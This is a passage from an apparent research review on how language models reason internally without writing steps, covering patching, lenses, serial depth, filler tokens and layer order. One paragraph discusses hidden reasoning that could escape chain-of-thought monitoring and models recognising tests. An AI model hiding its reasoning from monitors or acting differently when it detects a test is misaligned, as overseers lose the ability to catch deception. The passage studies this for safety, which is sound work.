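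The question about John Lennon's wife comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), an early study of silent reasoning in large models. They built 82,020 such questions and removed those that a model could answer from half the text, for example by completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". To read a state, they inserted it into a different prompt that makes the model describe it, then checked whether the output named the right person. The table shows the average layer at which this first worked, for questions the models answered correctly. The percentages show how often it worked at any layer.

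| Model | Layers | John Lennon, read at "Imagine" | Yoko Ono, read at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (49%) | 16.9 (71%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (46%) | 13.5 (74%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (63%) | 30.7 (86%) |

The intermediate name comes first, though in the largest model the averages are less than four layers apart. Each average covers only the questions where the method worked. The researchers found an intermediate fact, but they didn't look for a state that represents "spouse of" without a person. The fact also forms earlier in the prompt, at "Imagine", whereas in bare sums the calculation seems to happen only at the last token.

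The title refers to questions that a model gets wrong although it knows both facts. Biran and colleagues suspected that the model sometimes works out the first name too late, after the layers that could look up the spouse have already run. To test this, they copied a state from a later layer into an earlier one and resumed the computation from there. For up to 66 per cent of these questions, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs, so some of these successes may be luck. The figure also counts a question as solved if any pair worked, so it doesn't measure how well one fixed pair would work for all questions.

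Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that features for Texas were active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model uses the intermediate fact, and the mechanism that looks up the capital also works for another state. They also found features that promote the names of capitals in general, which come closer to an abstraction.

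A model can answer some questions correctly without using the intermediate fact. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three once researchers excluded questions with a direct association between the first entity and the last.

Qu and Gomes provide the best evidence so far that a model represents relations before names. They ran their probes on PhantomWiki, a collection of invented family histories with questions about who is related to whom. Llama-3.3-70B answered 4,672 of the questions correctly. By layer 22, a probe at the answer position could identify the relation words in a question (such as "mother") with 0.98 accuracy. Another probe had to distinguish people on the path to the answer from uninvolved people in the same article. It stayed at chance until layer 38, reached 0.59 at layer 39 and rose slowly to 0.66. The answer became fully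 readable only at layer 80.

This looks like the order in word problems, with operations first and values later, and the change comes within one layer of where numbers arrive in GSM-Symbolic. But the question contains the relation words, so the first probe may detect copied words instead of a plan, and 0.59 is not far above chance. Qu and Gomes call it a proof of concept.

### Concepts that a model could put into words

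A projection onto the vocabulary looks for the next token, which is a poor guide to concepts that the model may need but not say immediately. Researchers at Anthropic developed a different tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). For each layer, they measured how a small change in the stream affects the last layer at the same position and all later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix $J_\ell$, which they apply before the usual output step:

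$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

This "Jacobian lens" ranks words by how strongly a state inclines the model to output them, now or later. In Emma's problem, it could in principle show "addition" even though the next token is "8", whereas the tuned lens might discard that word.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect. The lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the request nor the reply. Across prompts, the readings were mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Abstract concepts appeared after that, and the upcoming output replaced them in the last layers. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

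"Halfway" is an abstraction, since it describes the state of a task without naming a number. The suppression experiment indicates that the model needs this kind of representation, which reading alone could not show. However, the lens produces a list of single words. A list with "subtract", "5" and "3" would not show which number the model subtracts from which, and the change from concepts to output gives little information about the order of operations and operands.

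### How deep a single pass is

A late first hop can lead to a wrong answer because a result from layer 30 can't return to layer 10 unless the model outputs it as a token and starts another pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the result of the one before, between two points that a person can read. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens.

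An operation may have at most two inputs, so adding four numbers takes two steps, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two sums. The Google DeepMind researchers give the example of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. The first hidden layer needs 2 steps, one to multiply and one to apply the activation function. The second needs 4 because it also has to add four numbers, and the output needs 3, for a total of 9.

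They used the same method to calculate a depth of at most 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. These figures are not numbers of reasoning steps, because adding up 4,096 products already takes 12 steps, and every layer contains several such sums. They are also upper bounds, since a shallower circuit might compute the same function and a model may not use all the depth it has.

The formulas are more useful for comparing designs. With $L$ layers, $T$ tokens and vectors of $D$ numbers, the depth of a transformer grows in proportion to

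$$L(\log T + \log D)$$

Longer inputs therefore add very little depth. For Gemma 3 27B, doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps to a total of more than 11,000. In a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from token to token, the depth grows in proportion to $(L + T)\log D$, so a long text allows a long chain of hidden steps. A model that reasons in vectors instead of words would have even greater hidden depth if nobody can read the vectors.

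Written reasoning gives a transformer more depth because each new token gets another forward pass. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, tried to transfer some of this benefit to a direct answer. They had Qwen2.5-0.5B solve 32 SVAMP problems with and without written reasoning, then took attention-head outputs from the tokens of the written solution and inserted them into the direct run just after the words "The answer is". Patching one head at a time had little effect. Patching a selected set of heads together moved the direct run's output towards that of the run with reasoning, but inserting random values did not.

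But the patched states may already contain the written answer. If the model has written "5 + 3 = 8", the heads at the "8" and at every later token have access to it, so patching them could transfer the result. Qu and Gomes found something similar with their probes: after a written solution, the final answer became readable at much lower layers because the text contained it. In the experiment by Dura and colleagues, states from a different problem also had an effect, though a weaker one. These states can't supply the right answer except by coincidence, so part of the effect must come from something more general, perhaps a signal that a number is due. A copied answer could explain the difference between the two effects. Taking states only from tokens before the result first appears would test whether it does, although even the state at "=" may predict the 8.

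### How much models solve without written reasoning

A bound on depth doesn't tell us which problems a model can solve. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and their co-authors measured this for 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that include mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. They prevented the models from writing any reasoning before the answer. For every question, they also estimated how long a person with a calculator, pencil and paper would need. They fitted a curve to each model's results, which we can write as

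$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of solving a question that takes a person time $t$, and $k$ sets how steeply the chance falls. The model solves half of the questions that take time $h$, and this is its time horizon.

GPT-5.5's horizon is about 3 minutes. The horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a 95 per cent interval from 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, it will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. The researchers also measured difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed for a correct solution. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens.

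A horizon of three minutes of human work does not mean that the model does three minutes of reasoning internally. Some questions test recall, and the model may already know an answer that a person has to work out. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the human times for benchmarks that lacked them. An answer of several tokens also takes several passes, so the horizon measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which can be more than it can do in one pass. However, requiring a short answer may lower the score of a model that normally reasons at length, because the format is unusual for it.

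### Work at tokens that mean nothing

Models can do more if the prompt gives them extra tokens, even meaningless ones. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, placed rows of dots or a counting sequence between a question and its answer. They tested two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and accuracy rose in both:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
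| Add the atomic numbers of two elements | 21% to 24% | 27% to 36% |
| Name the last letter of a state's capital | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% to 61% | 18% to 36% |

They also cite an earlier test by Ryan Greenblatt, in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18 to 34 per cent.

These filler tokens give the model more positions at which to work in parallel, but they don't make the network deeper, because a result from a high layer still can't return to a low one. The readings from DeepSeek V3 fit this. One problem begins with ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and asks for 3da − 79, so the intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Without filler, vocabulary projections at the answer position showed the early values of such a chain in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 dots as filler,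 the values appeared in the same layer order but at different dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the token where the model wrote it.

To check that the model uses these values, the researchers copied what the filler positions store for later tokens from one problem into another. For sums such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, the first problem's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time, compared with 6.4 per cent for the equations. The filler positions therefore affect the answer, though the model can usually use other sources too.

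How much work a model can do without writing it down matters to developers who read its written reasoning to catch deception or dangerous plans. Ward and colleagues think that three minutes' worth of unwritten work might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation is a test, but probably not enough for a complex long-term plan. They don't claim that current models hide such reasoning. It may also be possible to read unwritten work from a model's internal states. Brauer and colleagues projected the filler states onto the vocabulary, subtracted the average over many problems and gave the 50 leading tokens to another language model, which identified the intermediate values in 82 to 94 per cent of cases. The Jacobian lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional" when Claude recognised a test. But the tasks with filler have short, known chains of steps, and an intention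 would be much harder to recover than an intermediate number such as 81.

The evidence for abstraction before computation comes from far weaker models than GPT-5.5. Llama-3 8B, the source of the most detailed results, seldom solved even two-operation problems directly. Outside researchers can't patch GPT-5.5's internal states because its weights aren't public. The order of values in DeepSeek V3's layers shows that a model much larger than Llama-3 8B also works through a calculation in stages within one pass. But Brauer and colleagues looked for the values in that calculation, not the operations, so their readings don't show whether DeepSeek V3 represents "multiply, then subtract" before it has the numbers.

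## What the order of layers can and cannot show

A curve over layers shows where a measurement changes. To conclude from it that a model abstracts a problem and then computes the answer, a researcher has to assume, among other things, that information forms at the layer where it is first detected and that an average curve describes individual problems. Some of these assumptions are better supported than others.

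### Where the operation is worked out

Cheng and colleagues patched states only at the answer position, so their results show only what reaches that position. Llama-3 8B could have formed the addition in Emma's problem at "buys" in layer 5 or at the question mark in layer 10. Layers 13 and 14 would then only copy it to the answer position.

Each token has access only to earlier tokens, which limits where the model can settle the operation. After "Emma has 5 apples and buys 3", the question could still be "How many did she buy?", which requires no addition, so the state at "buys" can hold at most a provisional addition. The model has to settle the operation at the tokens of the question or later. In "Emma bought 3 apples and now has 8. How many did she have before?", for example, the verb suggests adding but the question requires subtracting.

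Qu and Gomes patched the question's tokens, and the effect of an extra operation fell to 0.21 by layer 36 of Llama-3.3-70B. But their prompts place an instruction about the answer format after the question, and they did not patch the instruction's tokens. By layer 36 the information had left the question's tokens, but it may have reached only the instruction's tokens and not yet the answer position.

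The evidence is more precise for numbers. The effect of replacing only the states at the number tokens dropped between layers 27 and 32 in Gemma-2-9B and between layers 31 and 37 in Qwen2.5-14B. Until then, the rest of the model was evidently still reading the numbers from their own tokens. There is no matching experiment for the words that determine the operation.

Such an experiment could repeat the patches between unrelated stories at every position in the question. For example, a researcher would take the state at the question mark of a problem in which the tide washes seashells away, insert it at the question mark of Emma's problem and check whether the model subtracts her numbers. The lowest layer at which this works, at any position, would be a good estimate of where a usable operation forms. Patching only the verb would be less informative, because "buys" and "eats" already differ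 at layer 0, so the patch might transfer the word instead of an operation.

The averaging method that Mamidanna and colleagues used on bare sums could also help, although their averages preserved the operators. Averaging over prompts with the same numbers but different verbs would remove the information about the operation that the other tokens have received. A researcher could then find the layer up to which the model can still answer correctly without this transfer between tokens.

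### Effects that grow with depth

Information accumulates in the residual stream, so patching the whole stream tends to have a larger effect at later layers, whatever order the information arrived in. A large effect at layer 18 means that enough information had arrived by then, but layer 18 itself may have done nothing special.

Comparing two rising curves is better, but it can still mislead. Suppose the operation and the numbers both build up steadily from nothing at layer 12 to full strength at layer 18, but a third of full strength is enough to change the operation, while changing the numbers takes two-thirds. The operation curve would then rise at layer 14 and the number curve at layer 16, even though both kinds of information built up together.

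An outcome that rises and then falls, like the answer 18 in the patches from Emma's problem to Tom's, is stronger evidence, because accumulation alone would not make it fall. But the model in the last paragraph would also produce this pattern. Around layers 14 and 15, the patch would carry enough of Emma's problem to change the operation but not the numbers, so 18 would rise. It would fall once the patch changed the numbers too. The experiment therefore shows only that the operation takes effect in lower layers than the numbers do.

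Other evidence has to show that the abstraction also arrives before the numbers. In Llama-3 8B, the scores of the number tokens rise only at layers 15 and 16, and in bare sums of three numbers, the last token does not need the other numbers until layer 15. Together with the rise and fall of 18, this makes the order at the answer position fairly secure for that model. A direct test on word problems would block attention from the answer position to the numbers, and to any tokens that hold copies of them, in all layers up to 14. If the numbers arrive later, the model should still answer correctly.

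Patching the output of a single component largely avoids the problem of accumulation. When Qu and Gomes patched only attention outputs, they found a spike at layer 40, which locates the transfer of the numbers much more precisely than a curve that keeps rising.

### How early is "first"?

Layer numbers from different models become comparable only after dividing them by the number of layers. For the models that Cheng and colleagues studied, this gives the following depths:

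| Model | Layers | Operation appears | Calculation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 13–14 (0.41–0.44) | 18 (0.56) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18–20 (0.64–0.71) | 22–23 (0.79–0.82) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 29–32 (0.60–0.67) | 36 (0.75) |

In the Qwen models, more than half of the layers have run before the operation appears at the answer position. "Abstraction first" therefore means only that abstraction comes before calculation; it need not happen in the early layers. In the three models, the calculation starts 5 of 32, 4 of 28 and 7 of 48 layers after the operation first appears, or about a seventh of the model's layers. This gap varies less between models than the positions of the two events do.

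Qu and Gomes report these boundaries for their stages:

| Model | Layers | Schema Abstraction ends | Operation Planning ends | Operand Binding ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 22 (0.28) | 36 (0.45) | 40 (0.50) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 11 (0.26) | 27 (0.64) | 32 (0.76) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 23 (0.48) | 31 (0.65) | 37 (0.77) |

The depth at which the operation is in place seems to depend more on model family than on size. In both Llama models, it is in place by about 45% of the way through the layers, although one model has nearly nine times as many parameters as the other. In both Qwen models, it is in place by roughly 65 to 70%. A result about Llama's middle layers may therefore not apply to Qwen's.

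The first stage ends between 0.26 and 0.48 of the way through the layers. This boundary marks only where a change becomes visible at one position, and the earlier layers could be doing many other things, at that position or elsewhere. The boundary therefore does not establish Qu and Gomes's conclusion that Qwen spends nearly half of its layers removing the story's surface details.

Both studies include Qwen2.5-14B. In this model, Cheng and colleagues place the operation at layers 29 to 32, and Qu and Gomes place the end of Operation Planning at layer 31. The two groups used different problems and measurements, so their agreement is good evidence that something about the operation changes around those layers.

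The results agree less closely on the later layers. Cheng and colleagues find that computation starts at layer 36, one layer before the numbers are in place according to Qu and Gomes. The mismatch may only reflect numbering or terminology. Some researchers call the first layer 0 and others call it 1, and Cheng and colleagues sometimes count the transfer of the numbers as part of "computation". The stages could also overlap, with some neurons starting to calculate while attention is still bringing in numbers. We can't tell which explanation is right from a one-layer difference.

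The boundary at layer 23 has no counterpart in the study by Cheng and colleagues. They looked for operators and numbers, and a schema without operations might not raise the score of "+". Results from the shared model therefore support the order of operation and numbers, but don't show whether a separate stage comes before them.

### What averages and thresholds can hide

Suppose that in seven of ten problems the operation arrives at layer 13 and the numbers at layer 15, while in the other three both arrive at layer 13. The curve averaged over all ten will show the operation at layer 13, along with a weak signal for the numbers that reaches full strength at layer 15. The weak signal comes only from the three problems that have no separate stages, but it looks as though a little information about the numbers arrives early in every problem.

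Something like this could explain why the log-probability of 8 already began to rise at layer 13 in the patches from Emma's problem to Tom's, but we can't tell from the published averages. A researcher could check by recording, for each pair of problems, the first layer at which 18 becomes more likely than 4 and the first at which 8 becomes more likely than 18. The share of pairs in which the first change comes before the second would be much better evidence about the order than the average curve.

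Averaging over problems can also make a sudden change look gradual. If the operation appears all at once, but at layer 12 in some problems and layer 14 in others, the average will rise gradually between those layers. A gradual average curve is therefore poor evidence that the model moves through the stages gradually on a single problem.

Qu and Gomes mark a boundary where similarity falls by at least 0.025 from one layer to the next and the fall stands out by at least three standard deviations. A fall of 0.02 in each of five layers would add up to 0.10 without producing a boundary, whereas a single fall of 0.03 could produce one. Because the rule misses gradual changes, the number of stages depends partly on the rule. However, it gives four boundaries in all three models, which would be unlikely if they were just noise.

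Most of these results also come from problems that the models solved. Under direct prompting, Qwen2.5-14B solves 16.2 per cent of the GSM-Symbolic problems and Gemma-2-9B solves 12.5 per cent, even fewer than Llama-3.3-70B. The Llama model's direct solutions cover 75 templates, compared with 100 when it writes out its reasoning, so the analysis leaves out some kinds of problem entirely. Running the same analysis on wrong answers could show, for example, whether the numbers arrive before the operation is ready in those cases.

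### Layers that can change places

The layers of a trained model always run in the same order, but that order may not matter much. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) tested this on eight GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers deleted one layer at a time, or swapped two neighbouring layers, and ran the models on ordinary text without further training.

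After a layer was deleted or two layers were swapped, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions, and swapping the last two layers did the same in the Pythia models. Most changes to the middle layers did little harm, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues interpret this as evidence that some operations in a forward pass can happen in either order.

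A difference of two layers between the operation and the numbers may still be meaningful. Most words in ordinary text require no calculation, and several studies that deleted or reordered layers found that performance fell much more on mathematics than on other tasks. The models that Lad and colleagues tested are also smaller or older than the Llama and Qwen models used for word problems.

Reordering layers could test whether the model must identify the operation before it moves the numbers to the answer position. In Llama-3 8B, a researcher could run layers 15 and 16 before layers 13 and 14. If attention copies the numbers regardless of the operation, the model might still answer correctly, since it needs the operation and the numbers only by layer 18. If the model uses the operation to select the numbers, the swap should substantially reduce accuracy, especially on problems that contain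 an irrelevant number. Only in the second case would the transfer of the numbers depend on abstraction. The layer curves are compatible with both cases, and no published result distinguishes between them.

Lad and colleagues also propose four stages, though theirs apply to text in general:

- Detokenization combines neighbouring tokens into words and names.
- Feature engineering builds up information about the context.
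- Prediction ensembling turns this information into candidates for the next token, starting at about the halfway point.
- Residual sharpening removes what is no longer needed.

They stress that the stages have fuzzy boundaries, that several can run at once, and that averages over many tokens may hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

These general stages could explain part of the result on word problems. If any next token becomes readable only in the second half of a model, then "8" would appear late even without a calculation. One control would be a problem that states its answer, such as "Emma has 8 apples. How many does she have?" If "8" became readable at the same layer in this control, its late appearance in the original problem would be weak evidence of computation. In Llama-3 8B, the operands become readable before the result, so the format of the residual stream can't be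 the whole explanation.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model works through a problem in steps, it should need more layers for problems with more steps. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) looked for this pattern, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, and found no sign of it.

They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the work of later layers. For the token that the model is currently predicting, nearly all layers matter. For tokens further on, layers in the second half have hardly any effect. To compare easy and hard problems, they combined the effects into a depth score:

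$$d = \sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

Here $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$, and $L$ is the number of layers. If a three-layer model has effects of 2, 1 and 1, the score is 1.75. If the effects are 1, 1 and 2, the score rises to 2.25 because skipping the last layer has a larger effect.

Csordás and colleagues calculated the score for 20 mathematics problems at each difficulty level of the MATH dataset, and for 20 questions at each number of hops in MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that chain several facts together. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of hops. They conclude that the models process everything with a fixed amount of computation, rather than solving subproblems and building on the results.

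The finding that stages occur at a fixed depth agrees with Qu and Gomes, who found the same boundaries in one-step SVAMP problems as in longer GSM-Symbolic ones. A stage can occur at the same layers however many steps a problem has, because training put the components it needs there.

The conclusion about subproblems is harder to accept for direct answers. The depth score counts only effects on future tokens, so it leaves out what the upper layers do at the answer position to predict the next token. That position is where the calculation in a word problem should happen. A model could add 42 and 20 at layer 20 and add 15 at layer 24 without changing the score.

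The same applies to another of their experiments, in which they replaced the state of one token in the prompt with an uninformative average, layer by layer, to see up to which layer the model needed it. In an arithmetic example given to Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the model, and tokens used in later steps of the calculation didn't matter for longer than those used in earlier ones. This is consistent with all the numbers moving to the last token at layers 15 and 16. It shows when the inputs reach the last token, but the model could still combine them there in several steps afterwards. Li, Huang and colleagues found some evidence of such steps in Qwen2.5-14B.

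The example fits slightly poorly with the claim that the operation arrives before the numbers, because the operator should then stop mattering a little earlier. But a two-layer gap would be easy to miss in a single example, and the model may handle a bare sum differently from a story problem.

The general pattern has exceptions. Qwen 3 32B used all its layers. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps, while further training of an existing Llama model on the same material changed little. So the design of these networks doesn't prevent them from using more layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain how the large models solve harder problems without using more layers.

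They also asked whether larger models do new kinds of work. For every pair of layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's states from the smaller one's. The predictions were best for layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. This supports comparing depth fractions within a family, and it fits the finding that the operation occurs at similar relative depths in Qwen2.5-7B and 14B. But the result comes from one pair of models, and the depth fractions in the tables above suggest that it would not hold between Qwen and Llama.

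### Mappings that fit any network

"The model first represents the operation, then the numbers, then the result" describes an algorithm. Researchers call an algorithm a causal abstraction of a network if changes to the network's states have the same effects as the matching changes to the algorithm. To test this, they need an alignment map, $\phi$, which translates a state into the variables of the algorithm. They translate the states from two runs, swap one variable and translate back:

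$$h_{\text{patched}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h), \phi(h'))\big)$$

$h$ is the state in the run that receives the patch, and $h'$ is the state that supplies the new value. If the variable is the operation, the network should now apply the new operation to the old numbers. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output.

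$\phi$ is usually linear, like the single directions in subspace patching, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, every network can be matched to every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different network states and that these states can produce every possible output.

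Suppose a network with random weights scrambles Emma's problem without losing any information. A sufficiently complex map can unscramble the network's state, compute that the problem requires addition and store this in a variable. When the researcher swaps the variable, the inverse map builds whatever state produces the desired answer. The map has done all the computation, yet the experiment appears to show an algorithm that the network never learned.

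Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated this in practice. With non-linear maps, they reached 100 per cent accuracy on sentences like the one about John and Mary in language models whose weights were still random. They also found maps for the smallest Pythia models, even though these models can't solve the task. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a good match, so the simplicity of the map carries some information. But they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

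In an earlier experiment on comparing pairs of items, the first layer of a small network was easier to match to the algorithm than later layers, but the difference disappeared with more powerful maps between the network and the algorithm. Finding a variable at one layer and not at another may therefore reflect the limits of the map.

With unrestricted maps, someone could presumably also match Llama-3 8B to an algorithm that brings in the numbers first and the operation last. This problem doesn't affect the patches by Cheng and colleagues, who copied whole states and trained no map, so nothing in their procedure could have been fitted to produce 18. There is also no reason to expect the same patch to favour 18 in a network with random weights. The theorem matters more for future work, because researchers who want to isolate a plan for several operations will probably have to train a map to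 find it.

### Four accounts of the same curves

The evidence for an order at the answer position does not show what the state at layer 14 contains. That state could be a coarse cue such as "the answer is larger than the first number", which would separate buying from eating without representing addition. Cheng and colleagues found that states from symbolic multiplication problems changed the answers to addition problems, although the answer is larger than the first number in both. This counts against that cue but does not rule out a finer one, such as "much larger".

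Testing small numbers could distinguish a cue about size from a real operation. Multiplication usually gives a larger answer than addition, but for 7 and 1 it gives 7 while addition gives 8. A patch from a multiplication problem should therefore move the model's answer towards 7 if it carries the operation, but to 8 or above if it carries "much larger". Another check is to track 17 and 19 along with 18, because a cue about size should make all three more likely.

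Recall of a stored template is harder to rule out, and testing for it requires problems with misleading wording. In the table, "untested" means that an account makes the prediction but none of the studies discussed here has checked it.

| Account | What it predicts | Experiment that separates it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered stages | As the patch moves up, the answer shifts from 4 to 18 to 8. This happens in most individual problems (untested). | Patches between Emma's and Tom's problems, scored separately for each pair | The average curves of Cheng and colleagues show the shift. |
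| A coarse cue about size | Patches raise 17 and 19 along with 18 (untested). A multiplication patch on 7 and 1 favours 8 or more (untested). | Scores of neighbouring numbers, and problems that contain a 1 | Patches from multiplication into addition count against a cue that only separates larger from smaller. |
| Parallel heuristics, with no separate operation | Transfer is weaker between unrelated stories. It also depends on which numbers the source problem contains (untested). | Patches between random templates, repeated with many pairs of numbers | Random and closely matched templates gave nearly identical effects, which counts against this account for the choice of operation. |
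| Recall of templates | Familiar wording determines the operation at layer 14 even when the question requires a different one (untested). | Patches from "Emma bought 3 apples and now has 8. How many did she have before?" into a problem with other numbers | None. The order of layers fits both recall and a fresh interpretation of the problem. |
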